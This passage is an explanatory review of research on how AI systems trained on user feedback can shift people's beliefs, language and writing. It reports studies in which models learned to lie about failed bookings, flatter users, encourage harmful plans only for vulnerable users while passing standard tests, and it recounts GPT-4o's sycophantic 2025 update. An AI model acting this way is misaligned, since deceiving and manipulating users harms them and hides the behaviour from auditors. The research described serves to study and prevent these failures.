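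Serving people's initial preferences can be unsafe, even though it gives the system no direct reason to change anyone's mind. If Bob had started out believing conspiracy theories, an assistant serving his initial preferences would keep showing him conspiracy content and would pull him back if he began to doubt.

The mathematics can't determine the right standard, because the same numbers can describe situations that people judge quite differently. Carroll and colleagues assign Bob's exact scores to a second person, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she's glad of the nudge once she's up. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana.

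Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. Under their most careful rule, the system acts only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. This rule protects Bob, but it also prevents the system from getting Diana off the sofa.

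They say standard preference training is like judging by final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it. By then, a flattering or overconfident answer may already have influenced the rater's judgment.

### Evidence from people and simulated users

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in which an AI picked up a bias from one group of people and passed it on to others. In one task, people with a slight bias judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad. An AI trained on their answers had a stronger bias, and new participants who worked with the AI became more biased themselves. Biases grew significantly more than when people interacted only with other people. Glickman and Sharot attribute this both to the way AI systems tend to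 exaggerate biases and to how people perceive AI. Participants were often unaware of the AI's influence.

These results support the part of the loop-gain illustration in which the model returns an exaggerated version of people's lean. To complete the loop, a developer would have to retrain the AI on the second group's answers. The experiments also concern quick judgements, such as those about faces, which may be easier to sway than values.

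Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model over many rounds on the reactions of simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, who responded with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the model on those reactions. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, political questions and advice on risky choices such as trying drugs.

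Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model began to encourage violence or drug use when a user wanted encouragement. The booking tool always failed, and users tended to respond badly when told about the error, so the model started telling them the booking had gone through. When users were unsure whether to do something risky, the model left out the drawbacks. On political questions, it agreed strongly with the user's view, however extreme.

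At first every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. The researchers therefore changed the therapy setting so that only 2 per cent of users did. The model learned to identify those users from descriptions of their character, and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main version, the descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect also appeared when the researchers removed that hint.

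The attempted fixes worked poorly. Even when safety examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, although the model scored better on standard tests. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead began talking users out of travelling, with remarks about the weather at their destination.

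Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the training. For the model that targeted 2 per cent of users, they showed no difference at all from the original model. Such tests don't contain the kinds of user that set off the behaviour, so an outside auditor who relies on them could miss it. Williams and colleagues conclude that finding the behaviour may require checking the model on conversations like those used in training, which only the developer has.

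It's harder to say how far these results apply to real users, because language models played the users and the researchers call the set-up for risky choices unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real people rewarding harmful answers would be enough to produce this behavior, but they didn't test this. The largest model they tried, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, also dates from 2024, so we can't infer from its results how often current assistants behave this way.

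Later studies of real people found similar patterns in what they reward. Research published in *Science* in 2026, and summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, found that users trust and prefer sycophantic assistants. Anthropic has found that users give higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. Röttger and colleagues found that approval and accuracy also conflict in AI-assisted writing.

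### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of its models in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

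The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Since OpenAI made the changes together, nobody can tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed.

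Several checks failed to stop the launch:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and none of the tests OpenAI required before launch measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

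OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the results of the user trial and went ahead with the launch. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check for this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage, and a model trained partly on users' ratings is likely to do well when users rate it.

The episode is strong evidence that a developer can unintentionally make an assistant more sycophantic and miss the problem despite a full set of tests. It is much weaker evidence of value drift. The update was fully available for only about three days, and OpenAI's account does not cover whether users' values changed or whether changed users then influenced a later model.

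In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first response, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The 2024 analysis by Carroll and colleagues suggests that this could help or hurt. A longer time horizon exposes harms that appear late. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks at first but erodes readers' trust, and YouTube explored longer-term training partly to avoid it. But a longer horizon also gives slow influence time to have an effect, as it did when Bob's two days became three. Someone who comes to depend on an assistant might report being satisfied with it for years.

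### What holds the incentive back

Developers train models on more than user ratings. OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update went wrong when the balance among these signals shifted, which suggests that the signals other than user approval had been helping.

Paid raters also give a model less to exploit than users do. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so training can't teach it to target one person's weaknesses. The model can still learn to exploit weaknesses that most raters share. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real raters on factual and coding questions.

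Much preference training scores one answer at a time. This considerably weakens the incentive to manipulate people gradually, because a system can't learn a strategy that takes twenty conversations if its training never covers more than one. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the process became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. Better methods might change that. The simulated assistants in their study had already learned to lie and flatter in conversations of one or two turns, so training on short exchanges protects much better against gradual manipulation than against immediate flattery.

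One-step training can also be part of a longer selection process. Suppose a company trains ten versions of an assistant one answer at a time, then releases the version whose users come back most often over the next month. No training step rewarded the assistant for changing its users, but selecting the version this way could. OpenAI's trials include usage patterns, though it hasn't said how much weight it gives them or how long it tracks them.

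### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained on users' reactions when it explained the April update. It also described ratings as a normal way of teaching its models to apply its rules. Other developers have gone further. In 2024, Williams and colleagues cited published accounts of companies repeatedly retraining chatbots on live user feedback. Scoring users' replies, as in *Learning through Discernment*, could extend this kind of training to people who never rate anything.

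The scale of the practice is much less clear. In its account of the April update, OpenAI doesn't say how many people's ratings it used, how it chose them, or how much weight it gave them relative to the other signals. Its August 2026 announcement was no more specific. Outsiders may know that users' reactions influence a model like this one but be unable to estimate the loop gain, which depends on how strong that influence is.

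## How a shared adviser could lock in a population's beliefs

Even a weak influence on each user can matter when everyone consults the same assistant. Suppose the assistant learns a little from each of a hundred people, and each of them gives its answers a little weight. When one of them asks it for a second opinion, the answer partly reflects their own earlier opinion and the opinions of others who have already consulted it. If they treat the answer as independent confirmation, they become more certain without learning anything new, and the assistant then learns from their greater certainty.

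*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) turns this idea into a mathematical model, simulates it with language models, and looks for signs of it in records of real conversations. The hypothesis is that the loop between people and AI will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. The mathematics is the strongest part of the case, but it proves less than the full hypothesis.

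### Counting the same evidence twice

Kumari's *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* gives an everyday example of the mistake that drives the model. A website tests a gadget and publishes a review. An AI system summarises the review, a second site turns the summary into a buying guide, and a third site rewrites the guide. An AI search tool later finds several pages that agree, although only one reviewer tested the gadget.

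In the model, N−1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity, μ. In every round, each takes a measurement that is right on average but has random error. A person's private estimate is the average of their own measurements. People don't talk to one another, but each sees the AI's aggregate belief, and the AI sees theirs. Everyone forms their aggregate belief by combining their private estimate with the beliefs they see, giving more weight to more confident sources.

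Confidence in the model can be counted in measurements, so a person with a confidence of 10 is as sure as someone who has averaged ten independent measurements. The AI multiplies each person's reported confidence by a trust level, λ1, before adding it to its own. People do the same to the AI's confidence with their own trust level, λ2. A trust level of 1 takes the reported confidence at face value, and a level of 0.1 counts ten reported measurements as one. In each round:

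AI's confidence (next) = its own measurements so far + (N−1) × λ1 × a person's confidence

Person's confidence (next) = their own measurements so far + λ2 × the AI's confidence

People who combine beliefs this way count their own evidence again every time they listen to the AI, because its belief already contains what each of them told it. The method would be right if the sources were independent.

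### The threshold

Confidence that goes from people to the AI and back takes two rounds to return, and the trip multiplies it by (N−1)λ1λ2. This is a loop gain for confidence. The threshold is

(N−1)λ1λ2 = 1

Below this threshold, recycled confidence shrinks with each pass through the loop, and total confidence grows steadily in line with the real evidence. Above it, recycled confidence grows exponentially and soon outweighs the evidence, which still arrives at one measurement per person per round.

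Suppose 100 people share one AI, so that N is 101. If both trust levels are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly at the threshold. If both are 0.2, it is 4. The equations above then give these figures:

| Round | Real measurements in the whole group | A person's confidence, trust 0.1 | A person's confidence, trust 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 505 | 9.6 | 35 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 32.5 | 1,019 |
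| 20 | 2,020 | 120 | about 1,050,000 |

With trust at 0.2, each person is more certain by round 10 than would be justified even if they had seen everyone's measurements. By round 20, they are overconfident by a factor of about 500.

Early errors then persist. In round 20, a person's own twenty measurements make up about 0.002 per cent of their confidence, so a surprising new result barely changes their belief. About three-quarters of the weight in that belief comes from what the group measured in the first two rounds, because those measurements have been through the loop the most times.

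Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's aggregate belief converges on the true value with probability 1 at or below the threshold and probability 0 above it. Their theorem as printed uses the symbol for private estimates, but the proof in their appendix concerns aggregate beliefs, and the result applies to those. Private estimates converge on the truth at any level of trust, because each is a plain average of more and more measurements. Their numerical tests show the same pattern. Runs with a product of 0.9 converged on the truth, and runs with 1.0 still moved toward it but with too much confidence. With 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value.

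### How false, and how likely

A belief counts as false here if it misses the truth by any amount. In the example with trust at 0.2, the early measurements come from 101 sources, so their errors partly cancel. By the same equations, the frozen belief is about as accurate as an average of 130 to 200 independent measurements. Someone working alone would need at least 130 rounds to do as well, so people could be better off with this flawed adviser than without one for a long time. But they lose the ability to keep improving or to notice if the true value changes.

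That reassurance depends on the early errors being independent. If the first users mostly come from one country or profession, they may share a bias that averaging doesn't remove, and the loop would preserve it. Many questions about values have no true answer, but views on them could still become rigid, with early users' leanings keeping most of their weight and new arguments counting for almost nothing.

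It's much harder to say whether real assistants are above the threshold. If the AI adds up its users' confidence, then with a billion users λ1λ2 would only have to exceed one in a billion, which makes lock-in look almost certain. If it averages their confidence, λ1 becomes 1/(N−1), the number of users cancels out, and lock-in requires λ2 to be above 1, meaning that people trust the AI's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues accept in a footnote that trust tends to fall as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. They don't estimate either trust level for a real assistant.

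In their view, personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, so the problem remains. The small ones are harder to lock in, though. With one person and one AI, the threshold is λ1λ2 = 1, so at least one of them must trust the other more than itself.

Qiu and colleagues also extend the proof to trust that varies between people and over time. Lock-in still follows if trust changes slowly enough and the combined product stays above some fixed number greater than 1. Lock-in may therefore occur despite some loss of trust. If the 100 people in the example halved their trust to 0.1 while the AI's stayed at 0.2, the product would be 2, which is still above 1.

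### A simulated population

The model represents a belief as a number, so to study beliefs expressed in words, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play both 100 people and the authority they consulted. They took four topics from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Two of the topics were whether population decline would be good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not stepping down from the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. The other two were the quality of public debate since Donald Trump's first election and the effect of *Citizens United*, a Supreme Court ruling on political spending.

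The researchers told each simulated person how much to trust the authority. In each round, every person consulted the authority, whose instructions included that person's belief and a list of beliefs from the group. The person then gave an updated belief in fewer than ten words. A larger model, GPT-4.1, rated every statement on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme view at each end.

Over 200 rounds, opinions on each of the four topics converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, the simulated people began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended tightly clustered around 0.9. The researchers report similar results across eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs.

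The simulated people were instructed not to call the issue complex and to take an "unambiguous stance", which may explain much of the extremity of the endings. The authority was instructed to choose one of the existing beliefs, which makes a compromise less likely. Even so, some simulated people moved towards hedged positions, more often with some language models than with others.

Agreement could also come from copying alone. Suppose 100 people are evenly split between two views, and in every round each of them copies someone chosen at random. By a standard formula from population genetics, they would all hold the same view after about 139 rounds on average, without anyone growing more confident. In all the runs that Qiu and colleagues describe, the authority learns from the group. Comparing these with runs in which it doesn't would show how much the feedback loop adds.

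One language model also played every person in the simulation. Copies of the same model are likely to find the same arguments persuasive, whereas real people have different memories, interests and friends. The simulated people also never received new evidence, so the simulation could show that their beliefs converged but not that they were locked in. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues say they want future simulations to include new evidence.

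### Looking for the loop in real conversations

WildChat is a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a website not run by OpenAI. It covers about a year, with a four-month gap in the GPT-4 data. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that opened with the same words as many others, because most of these seemed to come from software rather than people.

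They used language models to list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "meditation". They sorted more than five million concepts into a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups closer to the root. Most of their tests use only the 2.5 per cent of concepts with the strongest links to morality, politics or religion.

Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree:

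lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and B is the number in the smallest branch that contains both concepts in a pair. Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts and pairs typically share a branch of 100. Then T/B is 100, and the score is 0.5 because the logarithm of 100 is half the logarithm of 10,000. The score would be 1 if every pair had only the whole tree in common, and 0 if all the concepts were identical.

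Unlike a simple count of different concepts, the measure has the advantage of treating "prayer" and "worship" as closer than "prayer" and "taxation". But it's very sensitive to repetition, because it averages T/B before taking the logarithm. In the same tree, if 99 pairs in 100 were completely unrelated and one was identical, the average would be about 101 and the score would again be about 0.5. One topic that suddenly became popular could therefore lower the score sharply, even if people's other conversations stayed just as varied.

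Qiu and colleagues predicted that diversity in users' messages would fall over time, and that the trend would turn downwards when the website switched to a new version of GPT. They tested the second prediction with a regression kink design. They fitted one curve to the data before the switch and another to the data after it, then tested whether the slopes differed at the date of the switch. For example, diversity might fall by 0.001 a week before a switch and by 0.003 a week after it. Gradual changes, such as growth in the number of users, would normally bend the curve slowly, so a sharp bend on that date points to the new version.

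The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. By the researchers' main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three updates for which they had data. For the later of the two GPT-3.5 updates, though, four of the six measures they tried showed no significant change, and for one of those four the estimated change was upwards.

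The next analysis covered the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for each person's identity, language and length of use, among other things. All six estimates suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two were significant, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.030. (A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the updates made no difference.) Neither would pass a common correction for running six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008, although that correction is strict for measures this closely related. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07 and was based on 181 of the original 167,062 people.

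### Other explanations for the fall in variety

A changing pool of users could explain some of the pattern. If a new version attracted many people with similar interests, the variety of messages would fall even if no individual user had changed. The analysis of active users guards against this by comparing people with their own earlier conversations, but its evidence is weaker. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that people may have moved some specialised work from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, though they doubt that this explains the opposite trends in value-laden concepts.

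New abilities are a more serious problem because they arrive on the same day as the new version. Most messages to an assistant are requests, not statements of belief. A version that writes better school essays may attract more requests for essays on the same few moral questions, while one that declines more questions about religion may discourage people from asking them. Either change could bend the curve sharply without changing anyone's values.

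The kink design can at best show that a new version changed what people typed. It can't show that this happened because the version had learned from users influenced by earlier versions, as the lock-in hypothesis requires. A company could test that by randomly assigning users one of two updates that differ only in whether their training included recent user data. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and ask AI companies to run randomised experiments. They note that outside researchers could run some too, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

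### Knowledge collapse

Knowledge can also narrow without anyone becoming overconfident. Peterson (2024) argues in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* that language models tend to produce answers near the centre of what people have written, and that relying on them could gradually remove less common ideas from circulation. In his example, reported by The Decoder, someone asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". This is a real explanation, but it leaves out others that the person may never learn to look for.

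In Peterson's model, the truth is a distribution of ideas, with rare ones at the edges. People decide whether exploring is worth the effort to them personally, and those who explore also add to public knowledge. Public knowledge is an estimate based on the 100 most recent contributions, so rare ideas drop out unless people keep rediscovering them. If AI makes common ideas easy to obtain, fewer people may think the rare ones are worth the effort.

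The remedies therefore differ between the two models. People in Peterson's model need a reason to look beyond the usual answer. In the lock-in model, everyone already collects fresh evidence in every round, but they need to know how much of the AI's confidence came from them.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, focus on the effort people put into learning. When someone works out a problem, they learn about their own situation and add a little to shared knowledge. Good advice from an AI saves them the work, but shared knowledge loses their contribution. According to a summary from MIT, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, while very accurate AI can push shared knowledge below a tipping point, after which knowledge and the incentive to learn decline together. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects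 that this result depends on how sharply people cut their own effort when AI improves, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar don't measure. It also questions their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge.

The model most similar to the lock-in model is in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Each person receives one piece of evidence at the start, then repeatedly averages their beliefs with those of the people they listen to and with an AI's answer. The AI keeps updating towards a weighted average of everyone's beliefs. The population always reaches agreement, with or without the AI, so the researchers measure how far the shared belief is from the average of all the original evidence.

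If the AI updates quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves on having no AI across the range of societies considered. People in a majority group already hear one another's views repeatedly, and an AI that tracks current opinion repeats those views to them. Giving more weight to a minority helps when the groups are moderately separate but can backfire when they rarely mix. If the AI updates more slowly, some weightings can help. A company could therefore make shared beliefs less accurate by retraining more often, even if every new version described current opinion perfectly.

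Another study, *What and Whose Knowledge?* by Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), attracted press attention in autumn 2026. One article, Cawley's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (2026), had a headline warning of a "vicious cycle", but the study measured the variety of AI answers, not a cycle. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 prompts for each topic, and split the answers into about 70 million claims. Their score is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the answers. GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621, while the top Google results scored 3,110.

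Google's score was therefore 18.7 per cent higher than GPT-5's. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reported this as GPT-5 being 18.7 per cent less varied, but GPT-5's score was about 16 per cent lower than Google's. The true gap may be larger, since the researchers describe their search comparison as a lower bound.

Wright and colleagues also found that variety had generally increased over the previous three years, which counts against a steady collapse. Smaller models gave more varied answers than larger ones. These findings don't establish what users now know or believe. A person who reads one chatbot answer may learn more than someone who opens only the first of forty search results.

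### What could restore variety

Gulf News' *How AI cannibalism could affect ChatGPT and other AI tools* describes a study in which a single real data point prevented model collapse in simple statistical models, even when synthetic data vastly outnumbered it. Real data doesn't offer the same protection in the lock-in model. New measurements arrive in every round, but above the threshold they receive too little weight to prevent lock-in.

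Using several independent advisers could help more. If the earlier example's 100 people were split equally among ten separate AIs, with trust still at 0.2, the product for each group would be 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, well below the threshold. Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different model. They find that separate AI systems trained on local or topic-specific information improve learning in every society they consider, and that replacing these systems with one global system worsens learning on at least one topic. The benefit depends on keeping the systems separate, because ten brands that train on the same web pages, or on one another's answers, could behave much like a single adviser.

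Letting a model look up documents before it answers is another source of variety. In the tests by Wright and colleagues, it raised the diversity score by about 70 per cent on average, though topics connected with the United States gained more than those from many other countries. But AI answers can also find their way into the documents that models look up. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes an article about its suggestions. Journalists could copy one another before AI, but it took more work.

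People can also stop trusting an adviser that gives them bad advice. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, in which copying others is easy for each person but doesn't make the population better off, because fewer people learn things first-hand. In the simulations, adding an AI that tracks the population's average doesn't remove the paradox, but it disappears when people who get a bad result from copying then learn for themselves.

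This correction works best when failure is obvious. A cook whose cake collapses will look for another recipe, and a programmer whose code crashes will check the manual. But someone who gradually adopts an assistant's view of what they owe their parents may never see a result that makes them reconsider.

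## What has been measured in language and culture

The models of lock-in and knowledge collapse predict that people who share an assistant will grow more alike. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) raises the broader concern that language models push people to write and think more alike. It is a review with no new measurements, so the evidence has to come from experiments and from records of what people have said and written.

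The worry is that AI help can change the words people use, make their work more alike, and change their values. A student who writes an essay about her grandmother with an assistant's help might start saying "meticulous" to her friends. Her essay might resemble her classmates' essays more than it otherwise would have, or she might come to care less about her family and more about getting ahead. Any of these effects can happen without the others. Researchers have good evidence for the first two, but the same studies didn't test whether anyone's values changed.

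### Words people say aloud

Written text is poor evidence that people have adopted words from AI. "Delve" became more common in scientific abstracts soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but scientists who use AI to polish their abstracts haven't necessarily changed their own vocabulary. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference talks and found that words such as "significant" became more frequent in both. Speakers often prepare their talks, though, and an AI assistant may have helped with their notes.

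Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore studied podcasts. They kept only episodes with at least two speakers taking turns. Human coders listened to about 400 episodes for signs of unscripted speech, such as "um", repetitions and corrections. The researchers used those ratings to train a classifier, which was right about 90 per cent of the time. In the July 2026 version of the study, the filtering left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of conversation.

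Researchers identified the words ChatGPT favours by having three OpenAI models edit scientific abstracts and comparing how many abstracts contained each word before and after. "Delve" ranked first. They also checked each word's meaning in context, so that a mention of Taylor Swift wouldn't count as the adjective "swift".

The corpus had to be large because many AI-associated words are rare in speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) looked for 34 AI-associated words in unscripted podcasts, and some never occurred.

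### Building a comparison from other words

If people said "delve" more often in 2024 than in 2022, the word may simply have been on its way up. Yakura and colleagues needed an estimate of how often people would have said it without ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, which builds the estimate from a weighted mix of other words:

1. They removed the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve". If ChatGPT leads people to say "delve", they may say "explore" less, which would spoil the comparison.
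2. They kept the half of the remaining words that ChatGPT neither clearly favours nor clearly avoids.
3. From these, they chose the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar path to that of "delve" over the six years before the release.
4. They gave each word a weight of zero or more, with all the weights adding up to 1, so that the mix tracked "delve" as closely as possible over those six years.
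5. They kept the same weights after the release and measured the gap between "delve" and the mix.

In a made-up example, a word appears in 1.8 per cent of episodes before the release, and two comparison words appear in 1 per cent and 3 per cent. Weighting the comparison words by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8 per cent, an exact match. After the release, the comparison words appear in 1.2 and 3 per cent of episodes, so the same weights give a prediction of 1.92 per cent. If the word now appears in 2.88 per cent, it is 50 per cent above the prediction. The study does this calculation month by month, using logarithms of the frequencies.

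For "delve" in science and technology podcasts, five words made up 82 per cent of the mix: "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars". Their meanings are unrelated to "delve", but this doesn't matter because their use had followed a similar path.

To test whether the gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the procedure with each of the 100 comparison words in place of "delve". None departed from its own mix as sharply as "delve" did, relative to how well the mix had fitted before the release. This gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest the test can produce.

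### What could make the comparison mislead

The method assumes that ChatGPT didn't affect the comparison words. If it made people say "convey" more often, the mix would rise and the study would underestimate the effect on "delve", or overestimate it if people said "convey" less often. Yakura and colleagues can't rule out either effect, but they made both less likely by choosing words that ChatGPT uses at a normal rate.

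The use of comparison words can also change for unrelated reasons. "Dose" made up a fifth of the mix, and people probably said it less once the pandemic faded, as they did "vaccine" and "virus". That would pull the mix down and make "delve" appear to rise. But a simple count, with no comparison words, also shows "delve" about 1.5 times as common in months 13 to 18 after the release. The rise also appeared in four variations of the method, including other ways of choosing and weighting the words, and it remained after the ten channels that used "delve" most were removed.

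The change in word use could also have come from something else that happened at about the same time. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released earlier, trying 28 different months, and found almost no change in the use of words typical of ChatGPT. The change appeared only when the period under study reached the real release. It was largest for an assumed release date of September 2023, about ten months after the real one. That fits a gradual uptake, but it also means the timing alone can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of anything else that spread during 2023.

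### A rise and then a fall

The results for "delve" differ widely between kinds of podcast. The percentages show its use compared with the synthetic control.

| Podcasts | Months 13–18 after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (p = 0.01) | −15% (p = 0.25) |
| Education | +32% (p = 0.06) | −11% (p = 0.49) |
| Business | +31% (p = 0.04) | −30% (p = 0.07) |
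| Sports | −7% (p = 0.66) | −38% (p = 0.21) |
| Sample across categories | +9% (p = 0.22) | −35% (p = 0.05) |

The rise is clear in science and technology and plausible in education and business. In the broad sample, the rise could easily be due to chance, so the evidence doesn't show that English speakers in general began to talk like ChatGPT.

"Delve" is also an extreme case. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. The other eight became less common, two of them clearly. On average, use of the 36 words grew about 7 per cent a year faster than expected. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" has remained elevated. Words that ChatGPT avoids didn't become less common.

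The later fall in "delve" has at least two possible explanations. People may have avoided the word once newspapers and social media had made it a well-known sign of AI writing. Newer models also used it less, so people saw it less often. Both changes happened at around the same time, and the podcast data can't separate them. People's use of the borrowed word reversed within about two years, which suggests that AI influence on language doesn't always accumulate.

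### Borrowing words in an experiment

Researchers can't tell from podcasts which speakers used ChatGPT, so Yakura and colleagues tested the effect on individuals by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They told the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After each round, participants described the picture aloud. They used the chatbot's word 61 per cent of the time and the alternative 17 per cent.

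Participants then did puzzles for three minutes and described new pictures for an imagined human partner, with no chatbot present. They still used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for the alternative. When asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's in 63 per cent of cases. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

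Because the words were chosen at random, the experiment is stronger evidence of cause than the podcasts are. However, it covers only a single session, and the chatbot was unusually insistent because it was instructed never to repeat a participant's own word for something. The effect is about as large as the one people have on each other in conversation, so chatbots don't seem to be more influential than people in this respect. But a popular model that always says "mug" can repeat that habit in conversations with hundreds of millions of people, compared with the few dozen that one friend reaches.

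### Better stories, less variety

AI help can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether AI had been involved.

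Access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1 per cent and of usefulness by 9 per cent. Usefulness meant that the story suited its audience and could become a publishable book. Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4 per cent and usefulness ratings by 3.7 per cent. The writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test improved most, and the highest scorers hardly improved.

To measure variety, the researchers used a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They then scored how close each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Both increases are modest, at about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores in the group without AI.

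Offering five ideas from the same model instead of one added little variety. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several specialised assistants might expose writers to a wider range of ideas than one general assistant, but might also distract them.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by asking AI for an idea, but the stories as a group become less varied. A publisher judging one manuscript at a time wouldn't notice that loss.

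### Indian writers and American style

Homogenisation may also affect some groups more than others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, then emailed their boss to ask for two weeks' leave as a writing exercise. Some worked alone, and others saw short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with a keystroke. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

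The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, where 1 means identical embeddings. To see which group's writing had shifted toward the other's, the researchers compared each country's AI-assisted essays with the other's unassisted essays. AI suggestions moved Indian essays toward unassisted American ones more than they moved American essays toward unassisted Indian ones, though both effects were small.

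The reported statistics make these similarity results look more certain than they are, because the tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as separate observations when all the essays came from 118 people. A different check gives the results some support. The researchers trained a simple program to identify a writer's country, and its accuracy fell from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent when the writers had used AI. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Always answering "India" would have been right about 55 per cent of the time, so the emails written with AI contained little that the program could use to identify the country.

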